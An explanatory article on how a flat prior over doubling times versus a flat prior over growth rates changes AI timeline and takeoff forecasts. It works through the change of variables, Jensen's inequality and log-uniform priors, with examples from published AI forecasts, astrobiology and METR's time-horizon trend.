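# Uniform priors over doubling times and over growth rates in AI forecasting models

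## Growth rates, doubling times and the forecasts that use them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from a quantity that grows by doubling, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and a guess at how fast it doubles. A forecaster can state the guess as a doubling time or as its reciprocal, a growth rate measured in doublings per unit of time. Suppose two forecasters agree that some measure of AI progress doubles every 3 to 12 months, and know nothing more about it. The first spreads her belief evenly over doubling times from 3 to 12 months. The second spreads his evenly over growth rates from 1 to 4 doublings per year. Although the two ranges are equivalent, the second forecaster assigns a higher probability to fast growth.

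Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and how fast it will improve after that, use ranges like this one as inputs. How much the disagreement matters depends on what the forecast is for and how much data supports the range.

### Terms

If T is the doubling time in years and g is the growth rate in doublings per year, then g = 1/T. A quantity that doubles every six months has T = 0.5 and g = 2, so it grows fourfold in a year. That multiple, 2^g, is the yearly factor.

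| Doubling time (T) | Growth rate (g), doublings per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | about 1.4 |

A forecaster who does not know the doubling time T can use a probability distribution to describe how likely each value is. Her prior is the distribution she holds before using the data. For example, before seeing any scores on a new test, she might expect them to double every 3 to 12 months. The first few results will then shift this prior.

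A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length between two bounds. If the doubling time T is uniform between 2 and 10 months, the intervals from 2 to 4 months and from 8 to 10 months each have a probability of one quarter. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so 1 to 2 months is as likely as 2 to 4 months. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Values cluster around the median, and a value more than twice the median is as likely as one less than half of it.

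The mean is the probability-weighted average, and the median is the value with half the probability on either side. Suppose the doubling time T is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 12 months. Its mean is 6 months and its median is 4 months. The matching growth rates are 6, 3 and 1 doublings per year, with a mean of 3⅓ and a median of 3. The median doubling time of 4 months converts to the median growth rate of 3 doublings per year, but the mean doubling time of 6 months converts to only 2 doublings per year, which is below the mean growth rate of 3⅓.

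AI forecasts often have a long tail on the late side, where a tail is the part of a distribution far from its middle. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave his AI timeline a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is five years before it.

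A Monte Carlo model combines several uncertain inputs by drawing a random value for each from its distribution, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. If 300 of 1,000 runs reach the milestone before 2030, the model's probability of reaching it before 2030 is 30 percent.

### The principle of indifference

The usual justification for a uniform prior is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each of several cases when there is no reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, although he was critical of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). The principle works well for a prize behind one of three doors, where each door gets a probability of one third. It is harder to apply to continuous quantities, because there is more than one way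 to divide the same range into equal parts.

The classic case is Richard von Mises's puzzle of wine and water. A glass contains a mixture of the two, with at most three times as much of either as of the other, so the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. The problem is to find the probability that the glass contains at most twice as much wine as water. A uniform prior over the ratio of wine to water gives 5/8, the share of the range that lies below 2. But the ratio of water to wine describes the mixture equally well and also lies between 1/3 and 3. The same condition requires this ratio to be at least 1/2, and a uniform prior over it gives a probability of 15/16.

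The philosopher of science Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, discusses this puzzle alongside others with the same structure, such as the wavelength and frequency of light, or the density of a substance and its volume per unit of mass. Wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres cover frequencies from 600 to 750 terahertz, while wavelengths from 600 to 700 nanometres cover about 430 to 500 terahertz. A uniform prior over wavelength gives these two bands equal probability, but a uniform prior over frequency gives the first more than twice as much as the second. Doubling time and growth rate are another such pair.

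Uniform priors can also conflict when quantities are related by powers rather than as reciprocals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether the prior is uniform over side length, face area or volume.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that we assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. A distribution must therefore give consistent probabilities when the problem is restated in an equivalent form. In the wine and water problem, a log-uniform distribution meets this requirement when the ratio is inverted, giving a probability of about 0.82 whether one starts from the ratio of wine to water or of water to wine. But it is not the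 only distribution that is unchanged by inversion. A lognormal distribution centred on equal parts of wine and water, and cut off at the same bounds, is too.

Norton instead keeps the harmless part of the principle of indifference, that nobody should prefer one possibility to another without a reason, and drops the assumption that a probability can always express this lack of preference. Other critics would represent ignorance by a range of probabilities rather than a single number.

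A forecaster with a Monte Carlo model cannot fully accept these critics' position, because the program has to draw from some distribution. She can run it several times with different distributions, but each needs a justification beyond the range itself. A uniform distribution over doubling times in months and a uniform distribution over doublings per year are different assumptions about growth, even when they cover the same range.

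### From inputs to a date

A simple forecast of an arrival date needs a starting point, a target and a speed. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system able to do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods follows the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR, an evaluation organisation, had estimated that a model then at the frontier had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80 percent success rate.

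Jurkovic's central guess for the target was a horizon of 1.5 months of work, or about 250 hours. Getting there from 15 minutes takes a thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings. At the pair's central doubling time of 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months and end in late 2028. At 2.5 months each, the lower end of their 80 percent interval, they take 25 months, and at 9 months each, the upper end, they take seven and a half years. (This is illustrative arithmetic on their inputs and not a result they published.)

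Lifland and Jurkovic make several further adjustments before arriving at a date. In some runs, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, which by the same arithmetic would cut the 45 months to about 29. They also add time for making the system fast and cheap enough, account for companies having better models internally than the public sees, and include the effect of AI speeding up AI research. With these adjustments, their forecasting model's median date for Jurkovic's inputs was 2027.

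Other models calculate the speed of AI progress from its causes. Tom Davidson's framework, summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts with the amount of computation needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work. In the model, spending on research improves hardware and algorithms. Hardware and spending determine how much computation goes into the largest training run, and multiplying that amount by the efficiency of the algorithms gives "effective compute". The model has this AI arrive when effective compute reaches the training requirement. As AI takes over parts of the research, the inputs to effective compute grow faster.

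Three kinds of input recur in such models:

- Hardware: how fast the computing power available per dollar grows.
- Algorithmic efficiency: how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls, thanks to better methods.
- Returns to research (r): how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If AI does the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

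The first two are speeds, which one can state as doubling times or as growth rates. Returns to research have no unit of time, because they are the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of research input. Their reciprocal is the number of doublings of research input needed to double efficiency once. All three therefore involve a choice between a quantity and its inverse.

Forecast dates are sensitive to the assumed growth rates of computing and algorithms. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gave 2040 for the arrival of AI that matches people at cognitive work, with the settings he chose at the time. Computing and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

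### Arrival and takeoff

Forecasters use "timelines" for the time until a capability arrives and "takeoff speed" for the speed of progress after it. These are separate questions, since takeoff could be fast or slow whether the capability arrives early or late.

Sources measure takeoff between different pairs of milestones, so their figures are not directly comparable. Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming the second milestone comes by 2100, he gave about a 25 percent chance that the transition takes less than a year and about a 50 percent chance that it takes less than three. When he counted only tasks in AI research, the figures fell to about 10 and 30 percent. The AI Futures Project measures the time from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning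 AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its model gave a 26 percent chance, with Lifland's inputs, that this takes less than a year. He raised that to 30 percent in his own judgment, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

A third usage of "fast takeoff" compares rates of progress. Here the term means that one year or less brings as much AI progress as several years would at recent rates, and the number of years is stated each time.

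Takeoff forecasts depend on growth rates as directly as timeline forecasts do. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year in between, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold. (This arithmetic is also not his.) The two kinds of forecast also share inputs. When he lowered his median estimate of the training requirement by a factor of 100,000, which brings the arrival date closer, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25 to about 40 percent.

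When growth is steady, N doublings take N × T, so the time to reach a fixed target is proportional to the doubling time T. The number of doublings in a fixed period is the growth rate g multiplied by the length of the period, so the amount of progress in a year depends on the growth rate. This gives forecasters some reason to use doubling times when estimating how long a target will take and growth rates when estimating how much progress will happen by a given date, but it is not evidence about which values are likely.

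### The distributions that published models use

Published AI models rarely use literally flat priors over doubling times, and most use lognormal or log-uniform distributions instead. Lifland and Jurkovic gave their doubling time of 4.5 months a lognormal distribution, with 80 percent of the probability between 2.5 and 9 months. Davidson and Houlden, in a later model of takeoff through software from the research group Forethought, drew the main inputs from log-uniform distributions. If the doubling time T is lognormal, so is the growth rate g, and the same holds for log-uniform distributions. A modeller who uses either kind therefore avoids the plain form of the wine and water puzzle, but still has to choose the bounds and the shape.

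Two forecasters can write down the same numbers and still get different means, tails and chances of a fast takeoff if one uses a flat prior over doubling times and the other a flat prior over growth rates. The prior is not necessarily the largest source of disagreement between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model put the median date for full coding automation roughly three to five years later than its earlier model did, mainly because the group changed how it modelled the automation of AI research, and less because of new evidence. But the group acknowledges that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. When a parameter is guessed, there is little data to correct a badly chosen prior.

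## What a flat distribution over one quantity implies about its reciprocal

Each doubling time corresponds to exactly one growth rate, so a forecaster's probabilities for doubling times determine her probabilities for growth rates. If she spreads her belief evenly over doubling times from 3 to 12 months, her distribution over growth rates is not flat.

### The change of variables

Suppose the doubling time T is uniform between a and b years. To find the distribution of the growth rate g = 1/T, start with the probability that g is below some value x. The growth rate is below x exactly when the doubling time is above 1/x, so

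P(g < x) = P(T > 1/x) = (b − 1/x) / (b − a).

The probability density of g is the rate at which this probability rises as x increases. Differentiating with respect to x gives

density of g = 1 / ((b − a)g²), for g between 1/b and 1/a.

If the doubling time is uniformly distributed between 3 and 12 months (0.25 to 1 year), the growth rate g, in doublings per year, has density 4/(3g²). This density is about 1.33 at one doubling per year and 0.083 at four, one-sixteenth as high.

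The squared term is easier to understand if one counts the months of doubling time covered by growth-rate bands of equal width. Growth rates from 1 to 2 doublings per year correspond to doubling times from 12 down to 6 months, a range of six months. Rates from 2 to 3 cover the two months between 6 and 4, and rates from 3 to 4 cover only the month between 4 and 3. In general, the band from g to g + d covers d/(g(g + d)) years of doubling time, which is close to d/g² when the band is narrow.

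The reverse calculation works the same way. If the growth rate g is uniform between 1/b and 1/a, then

density of T = ab / ((b − a)T²), for T between a and b.

A uniform prior on growth rates from 1 to 4 doublings per year implies a density over doubling times that is sixteen times higher at 3 months than at 12. Half of the probability lies on doubling times between 3 and 4.8 months, the shortest fifth of the 3-to-12-month range.

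Statisticians have long known this result. Gordon (1998), in *Artificial Neural Network Modeling of Forest Tree Growth*, derives the same inverse square and points out that anyone who assumes complete uncertainty about a quantity also assumes that its reciprocal is more likely to be near zero than far from it. Starting with complete uncertainty about the reciprocal would instead make the original quantity more likely to be near zero.

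The table compares three priors over the same range. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability of a band is log(upper end / lower end) / log 4, so the band from 1 to 2 doublings per year has probability 1/2.

| Doubling time between 3 and 12 months | T flat | Log-uniform | g flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1 to 2 doublings per year | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of 2 to 3 doublings per year | 22% | 29% | 33% |
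| Chance of 3 to 4 doublings per year | 11% | 21% | 33% |
| Median doubling time | 7.5 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Mean doubling time | 7.5 months | 6.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Mean growth rate, doublings per year | 1.85 | 2.16 | 2.5 |
| Mean yearly factor | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

The chance of more than 2 doublings per year is 1/3 if the prior is flat over the doubling time T, 1/2 if it is log-uniform, and 2/3 if it is flat over the growth rate g. More than 2 doublings per year is therefore twice as likely with a flat prior over g as with a flat prior over T, and more than 3 is three times as likely.

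### How the width of the range sets the size of the effect

Let k be the ratio of the longest doubling time to the shortest, so that k = b/a. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is √(ab), which for 3 to 12 months is 6 months: twice the shortest value and half the longest. Call the doubling times below this midpoint the faster half of the range. A log-uniform prior gives the faster half a probability of 1/2 by construction. If T is flat, the probability is the share of the range that lies below the midpoint:

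(√(ab) − a) / (b − a) = (√k − 1) / (k − 1) = 1 / (√k + 1).

The last step uses k − 1 = (√k − 1)(√k + 1). If the distribution over g is flat instead, the same calculation on growth rates gives √k / (√k + 1). Both results depend only on the ratio of the bounds a and b.

All four ranges in the next table have their midpoint at 6 months, or 2 doublings per year.

| Range of doubling times | k | Faster half, T flat | Faster half, g flat | Mean growth rate, T flat | Mean growth rate, g flat |
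|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7.2 months | 1.44 | 45% | 55% | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| 3 to 12 months | 4 | 33% | 67% | 1.85 | 2.5 |
| 2 to 18 months | 9 | 25% | 75% | 1.65 | 3.33 |
| 1 to 36 months | 36 | 14% | 86% | 1.23 | 6.17 |

The choice between a flat prior over doubling times and a flat prior over growth rates barely matters when the longest doubling time is less than one and a half times the shortest. When doubling times range from a month to three years, a flat prior over doubling times puts most of its probability on slow growth, while a flat prior over growth rates puts about as much on fast growth.

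The odds in favour of the faster half are 1 to √k if T is flat and √k to 1 if g is flat, so switching from a flat prior on T to a flat prior on g multiplies the odds by k. Widening the range in this way therefore makes the prior favour slow growth more strongly if T is flat, and fast growth more strongly if g is flat, even though people usually widen a range because they want to claim less.

### Converting a prior and choosing a new one

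A forecaster can convert her distribution over doubling times into one over growth rates by a change of variables, which alters none of her predictions. If she gives a 1/3 chance to a doubling time below 6 months, she gives a 1/3 chance to more than 2 doublings per year. Her Monte Carlo model can draw a doubling time T and compute 1/T wherever a formula needs a growth rate, or it can draw a growth rate g from the density 4/(3g²). The forecasts will be the same, apart from random variation between runs.

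Alternatively, she can go back to the range, note that it runs from 1 to 4 doublings per year, and declare a flat distribution over that. This is a new prior with different predictions, even though the edit to the program may be a single line. (A modeller who has already run the simulation can obtain the new forecast by reweighting the draws in proportion to 1/T².)

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use this distinction to test rules that generate priors. A rule passes if applying it to one quantity and converting the result to another gives the same prior as applying it directly to the second. Such a rule is invariant under reparametrisation, meaning that its result doesn't depend on which quantity is used to describe the unknown. Their example is the fraction θ of black balls in an urn. The principle of indifference gives a flat density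 over θ, which converts to a density of 2√θ over √θ. Applied directly to √θ, the principle gives a constant density of 1, so it fails the test for continuous quantities.

A flat distribution over a finite list of values is also flat over their reciprocals, because taking reciprocals only relabels the items. If the doubling time must be 3, 6 or 12 months and each has probability 1/3, then growth rates of 4, 2 and 1 doublings per year also have probability 1/3 each. However, a forecaster who approximates a continuous range by a list still has to choose the list. Evenly spaced doubling times of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, weighted equally, have a mean of 7.5 months. Evenly spaced growth rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings per year correspond to doubling times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which have a mean of 6.25 months.

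Calling a prior "uniform" also tells the reader little unless one names the quantity over which it is uniform. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes that a continuous quantity can always be rescaled so that its distribution is uniform. For example, a lognormal prior over doubling times is uniform over the percentiles of that lognormal.

### Medians and means

Taking reciprocals reverses the order of positive numbers, so the median doubling time converts directly to the median growth rate. Other percentiles also convert, but low percentiles of one become high percentiles of the other. For example, when T is flat from 3 to 12 months, its 10th percentile is 3.9 months, so the 90th percentile of g is about 3.1 doublings per year.

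Means do not convert, because an average depends on distances as well as ranking. Jensen's inequality is the general result. For a function whose graph curves upwards, the mean of the function is at least as large as the function of the mean, and 1/T is such a function for positive T. In this case the proof takes one line of algebra. If m is the mean doubling time, then for every T

1/T = 2/m − T/m² + (T − m)² / (Tm²).

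Averaging both sides over the distribution of T gives

mean of 1/T = 1/m + mean of (T − m)² / (Tm²).

The last term is positive unless T is known exactly, in which case it is zero. It grows with the squared distance from the mean, so it is larger when the range of T is wider. With T flat from 3 to 12 months, 1/m is 1.6 doublings per year and the mean growth rate is 1.85, a gap of about 0.25.

How to read a forecast stated as an average depends on whether it averages doubling times or growth rates. A log-uniform prior over 3 to 12 months gives equal probability to doubling times above and below 6 months. The slower half accounts for two thirds of the mean doubling time because its doubling times are longer. The faster half has higher growth rates, so it accounts for two thirds of the mean growth rate.

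A forecaster using this prior can therefore make two correct statements that seem to conflict. The expected time to complete ten doublings is about 65 months, but the expected number of doublings in 65 months is about 11.7. This happens because averaging over times gives more weight to slow cases, while averaging over amounts of progress gives more weight to fast ones. Averaging the yearly factor 2^g gives fast growth even more weight, because each extra doubling per year multiplies the factor by two. The medians are consistent, since the median time to ten doublings is 60 months and the median number of doublings in 60 months is ten.

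### Bounds near zero

Forecasters are often more confident about the middle of a range than about its ends, and flat priors can be very sensitive to an end close to zero. Suppose the longest plausible doubling time stays at 12 months while the shortest falls from 3 months to 1 month and then to a tenth of a month, or about three days.

| Shortest doubling time | Chance of more than 2 doublings per year, T flat | Log-uniform | g flat |
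|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 month | 45% | 72% | 91% |
| 0.1 months | 50% | 86% | 99% |

With a flat prior over doubling times, lowering the minimum doubling time adds only a short span of months, and so little probability. The chance of more than 2 doublings per year cannot exceed one half, however small the minimum. The mean growth rate does rise without limit, because a few very fast cases contribute more and more to it. In the three rows, it goes from 1.85 to 2.7 to 4.8 doublings per year. With a flat prior over growth rates, the same change extends the range to 120 doublings per year. Almost all of the probability moves to the newly added rates, and the mean rises from 2.5 to 60.5.

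The reverse problem occurs when the growth rate can approach zero. A flat prior over 0 to 4 doublings per year has a median of 2, which is a doubling time of 6 months, but the mean doubling time is infinite. Growth rates just above zero have small probabilities, but they produce doubling times long enough to make the mean diverge. In a Monte Carlo model, the mean arrival date would tend to get later as the number of runs increased, while the median date would be stable.

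### The same three priors in a published analysis

Spiegel and Turner (2011) used real data to compare a flat prior over a rate, a flat prior over its reciprocal and a log-uniform prior. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, they asked how much we can learn from life's early appearance about the rate at which life arises on planets like the young Earth. They measured the rate in events per billion years, so its reciprocal is the average waiting time.

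In the "optimistic" scenario, life appeared within 0.2 billion years of the planet becoming habitable. It had to appear within 3 billion years to leave time for intelligent observers to evolve. Life is almost certain to appear within the first 0.2 billion years if the rate is very high, but the probability is only 1/15 if the rate is very low, because life is then equally likely to appear at any point in the 3 billion years. The evidence can therefore favour a high rate over a low one by a factor of at most about 15.

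Spiegel and Turner considered rates from a thousandth to a thousand events per billion years, so k is a million and √k is a thousand. By the rule in k, the prior chance that the rate is above one event per billion years is about 0.1 percent with a flat prior over waiting times and 99.9 percent with a flat prior over rates. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 15 could raise the lower figure to about 1.5 percent at most. These percentages are illustrative arithmetic on their bounds, not results they published. In their full calculation, the data barely changed the distribution under either flat prior, which is consistent with this arithmetic. The data made a visible difference only under the log-uniform prior, where they lowered the chance of a rate below one event per billion years from 50 to 12 percent.

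Spiegel and Turner also concluded that an earlier, more optimistic analysis got its result from an unstated prior. That prior was in effect flat over the probability that life arises within a billion years. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) converts it into a prior over the timescale μ and gets a density proportional to 1/μ², which is again an inverse square.

When an input to an AI forecast has little data behind it, the prior can outweigh the evidence. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, propose measuring a prior's contribution by how many more observations an analyst with a baseline prior would need to reach the same level of certainty. In the origin-of-life case there is essentially one observation, so a wide flat prior overwhelms it. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*,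 reported the evidence separately from any prior by comparing how well fast and slow origins of life predict the timing in the geological record. The comparison favored fast origins by a factor of at least 2.8 with the least disputed fossils, or 8.7 with older, more contested traces. Readers can combine either factor with their own prior odds.

### Families that keep their form

Log-uniform and lognormal priors keep their form under reciprocals because the logarithm of g is minus the logarithm of T. If log T is uniform between a and b, then log g is uniform between −b and −a. If log T is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then log g is normal with mean −μ and the same σ. Few families have this property. For example, the reciprocal of a variable with a normal distribution, or with the inverse Gaussian distribution sometimes used for waiting times, belongs to a different family.

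Kipping treats the two flat priors and the log-uniform prior as members of one family, with densities proportional to a power of the rate. If the density of T is proportional to T^n, the density of g is proportional to g^(−n − 2). A flat prior on T, with an exponent of 0, therefore gives g an exponent of −2, and an exponent of −2 on T gives a flat prior on g. Only an exponent of −1, which is the log-uniform prior, stays the same.

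Even with a log-uniform or lognormal prior, the reciprocal of the mean doubling time is not the mean growth rate. Suppose the doubling time is lognormal with a median of 6 months and an 80 percent chance of lying between 3 and 12. Its mean is about 6.9 months, which converts to 1.7 doublings per year, while the mean growth rate is about 2.3. The lognormal also puts no upper bound on the growth rate, and its tail is heavy enough to make the mean yearly growth factor infinite. Estimates of the average size of some quantity after a year will then be unstable unless the modeller cuts off the tail.

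There is a long-standing argument that log-uniform priors are right for positive quantities in general. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), the statistician Jeffreys recalled a rule, which he attributed to Laplace, of using a uniform prior for a quantity that can take any real value and a uniform prior over the logarithm for one that must be positive. The motivation was the kind of consistency that Jaynes required. For example, some methods of measuring an electron's charge give the charge and others give its square, and a log-uniform prior over one is also log-uniform over the other.

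*Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* derives the same prior from indifference to scale. If multiplying a quantity by any constant should leave the prior unchanged, the density must be proportional to one over the quantity. This density has infinite total probability over all positive numbers, so a forecaster has to set bounds.

Symmetry does not determine where those bounds should be. In the last table, lowering the shortest doubling time from 3 months to 1 month raised the log-uniform chance of more than 2 doublings per year from 50 to 72 percent. Keeping the original bounds but switching to a flat prior over growth rates raised it less, to 67 percent. Kipping rejected the log-uniform prior as an objective choice because his results changed when he lowered its minimum rate from a thousandth to a millionth of an event per billion years. He replaced it with a prior over the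 fraction of reruns of Earth's history in which life would appear, and that fraction has natural limits of 0 and 1. Doubling times have no equivalent limits.

A log-uniform prior may also misrepresent what people know. *Jeffreys Priors versus Experienced Physicist Priors* (D'Agostini, 1998) gives the example of someone measuring a page. A log-uniform prior over the size of the error treats errors of about a micrometre, a millimetre and a centimetre as equally plausible, which nobody who has used a ruler believes. D'Agostini suggests a lognormal centred on 1 millimetre, with about 95 percent of the probability between 0.5 and 2.2 millimetres. He chooses it because it fits the experience of people who measure things, not because the reciprocal of a lognormal quantity is also lognormal. A forecaster who thinks a doubling time of about 6 months is much more likely than one near either end of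 her range has similar grounds for using a lognormal.

If a quantity has a log-uniform distribution, so does its reciprocal, but a sum of such quantities generally does not. Physicists met this problem with neutrinos, particles whose three tiny masses they have not measured individually. They also do not know whether two of the masses are light and one is heavier (the normal ordering) or one is light and two are heavier (the inverted ordering). *Strong Bayesian Evidence for the Normal Neutrino Hierarchy* (2017) assigned a uniform prior to the logarithm of each mass and obtained odds of 32 to 1 for the normal ordering. According to *Maximum-Entropy Priors with Derived Parameters in a Specified Distribution* (2018), later work traced this result mostly to the prior. That paper also shows that log-uniform priors on the separate masses imply a very different distribution over their sum. *Neutrino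 Mass Priors for Cosmology from Random Matrices* (2017) adds that the lower bound for such a prior on the lightest mass is arbitrary and so is a further assumption.

In AI forecasts, effective compute is a product of several factors, so the growth rates of those factors add. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each double every 3 to 12 months, with independent log-uniform priors. Their combined growth rate then lies between 2 and 8 doublings per year. A log-uniform prior over that total would give a 50 percent chance of more than 4 doublings per year, but summing the two rates under their separate priors gives about 58 percent. A modeller who uses independent log-uniform priors to be neutral about the components therefore cannot also have a log-uniform prior over the total.

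Jeffreys later proposed a more general rule that does not always give a log-uniform prior. As Gordon explains, the rule sets the density according to how precisely the planned measurement would determine each possible value, and it gives matching priors whichever quantity one starts from. The prior therefore depends on the instrument. In an example from *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, the prior is flat over a particle's mass if the instrument measures mass with a constant error, and flat over the square of the mass if it measures the square with a constant error.

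The rule's priors convert correctly between units, but they have the awkward property of depending on the method of measurement, even when the forecaster knows the same things about AI progress. If researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance over time, with errors of a known constant size, they measure the growth rate g with the same precision whatever its value, so the rule recommends a flat prior over g. If they instead time individual doublings, the rule recommends a flat prior over the doubling time T when the timing errors are constant, and a log-uniform prior when the errors are proportional to T.

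## Hardware and algorithmic efficiency: how much the measured trends settle

Researchers have measured several of the growth rates that AI forecasts need. When a measurement's error is small relative to the growth rate, the choice of prior makes little difference. The error is small enough for METR's trend in time horizons and for the trend in the price of computing, but not for the efficiency of AI algorithms, where one estimate from late 2025 ranges from no growth to a 50-fold gain in a year.

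### From a fitted line to a doubling time

Researchers usually measure exponential growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the quantity over time. With logarithms to base 2, the line rises by one unit each time the quantity doubles, so its slope is the growth rate g in doublings per year. Because the data points scatter around the line, the slope has a standard error s, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the growth rate runs from about g − 2s to g + 2s. Taking reciprocals of g and of both ends of this interval gives the doubling time and its interval.

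The interval is symmetric for the growth rate but lopsided for the doubling time. Suppose the slope is 1.5 doublings per year with a standard error of 0.5. An interval of two standard errors either side puts the growth rate between 0.5 and 2.5, and the doubling time is 8 months with an interval from 4.8 to 24 months. The upper end is 16 months from the estimate and the lower end only about 3. If the standard error is 0.75, the growth rate interval runs from 0 to 3, and the doubling time can be anything from 4 months upwards. With an even larger error, the interval includes negative growth rates, which would mean the quantity is shrinking.

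Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance halves about every 8.4 months. As a check, they repeated the estimate without transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. This removed roughly half of their data. The central estimate barely moved, to 8.8 months, but the 95 percent interval now ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

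Read as a range of doubling times, that interval appears to include zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress. It makes more sense when converted to growth rates. A doubling time of 34.8 months is 0.34 doublings per year, and −30.6 months is 0.39 halvings per year. Doubling times between these limits correspond to faster growth or faster decline, so the interval, taken literally, excludes rates close to zero. But the result was no longer statistically significant, so it could not rule out zero growth.

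### Sevilla's case against doubling times

Sevilla (2021) argues in *Jaime Sevilla's Quick takes* that AI forecasters should stop using doubling times. (The thread began in 2021, but he added this argument in September 2023.) His colleagues at Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, had been debating for months how to report growth. He accepts that doubling times are familiar and intuitive, but finds them very awkward to calculate with. In his example, if the cost of training runs doubles every 0.6 years and the computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the computation in a training run doubles every 1/(1/0.6 + 1/2.5) years, or 0.48 years, which few people can work out in their heads.

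Sevilla prefers to measure growth in orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If three components grow by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 orders of magnitude per year, the total grows by 1.0. At that rate, going from training runs of 10^25 operations to runs of 10^30 takes five years.

He also says that the uncertainty ranges for some of Epoch's estimated doubling times ran from days to years, which the staff thought had to be wrong. The ranges turned out to be that wide because doubling times are very sensitive to noise. A little noise can produce the long end of such a range, because growth rates of 0.5 and 0.25 doublings per year look similar on a graph but have doubling times of two and four years. The short end takes more noise, since a doubling time of ten days means about 36 doublings per year, so the growth rates behind these estimates must have been very uncertain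 too.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied the same day. He agreed that change per unit of time is easier to work with than time per unit of change, but weakly preferred doublings per year. He pointed out that one doubling per year is already fast growth, and that English has a word for a doubling but none for a tenfold increase. He acknowledged that people might find factors of ten more intuitive. Another commenter suggested the yearly growth factor, and Sevilla answered that Epoch's dashboard already used it by default. Sevilla thought the public would understand it better, although multiplying is harder than adding.

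Sevilla's and Christiano's preferred units are equivalent for choosing a prior. An order of magnitude is 3.32 doublings, so a prior that is flat over the growth rate in one unit is also flat in the other. Such a prior is not flat over doubling times or yearly growth factors.

### When the data overrule the prior

A posterior is the distribution you get by combining a prior with data. If the error in a measured growth rate follows a bell curve, a flat prior over growth rates gives a posterior with the same bell curve, centred on the measurement. With a flat prior over doubling times instead, the change of variables multiplies that curve by 1/g², where g is the growth rate, which favours slower growth.

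When the bell curve is narrow, this multiplication moves it towards zero by about 2s²/g and leaves its shape almost unchanged. As a fraction of the growth rate, the shift is about 2(s/g)², or twice the squared relative error. For larger errors, the shift exceeds this approximation. The table gives exact values for the peak of the distribution over growth rates.

| Relative error (s/g) | Standard errors between the estimate and zero | Fall in the peak growth rate |
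|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 2% |
| 20% | 5 | 9% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 24% |
| More than 35% | Fewer than 2.8 | No peak near the estimate |

In the last row, the factor 1/g² outweighs the data, so the density keeps rising as the growth rate falls to the slowest rate the forecaster allows. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant when it is about two standard errors from zero, so a trend can be statistically significant and still be too weak to outweigh a flat prior over doubling times.

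METR's time horizons are an example of a trend that does overrule it. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks. For models released since 2023, the horizon at a 50 percent success rate had doubled every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. This corresponds to 2.79 doublings per year, with an interval of 2.27 to 3.41. If the interval is a 95 percent one, the relative error is about 10 percent. Moving from a flat prior over growth rates to a flat prior over doubling times therefore lowers the growth rate by about 2 percent, which lengthens the doubling time from 131 to 134 days. (This is illustrative arithmetic and not a result that METR published.)

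METR's interval is also nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The upper end is 1.23 times the central estimate, and the central estimate is 1.22 times the lower end. The interval extends further on the slow side when measured in days, with 30 days above the estimate and 24 below, but further on the fast side when measured in doublings per year. A lognormal distribution would summarise it well in either unit.

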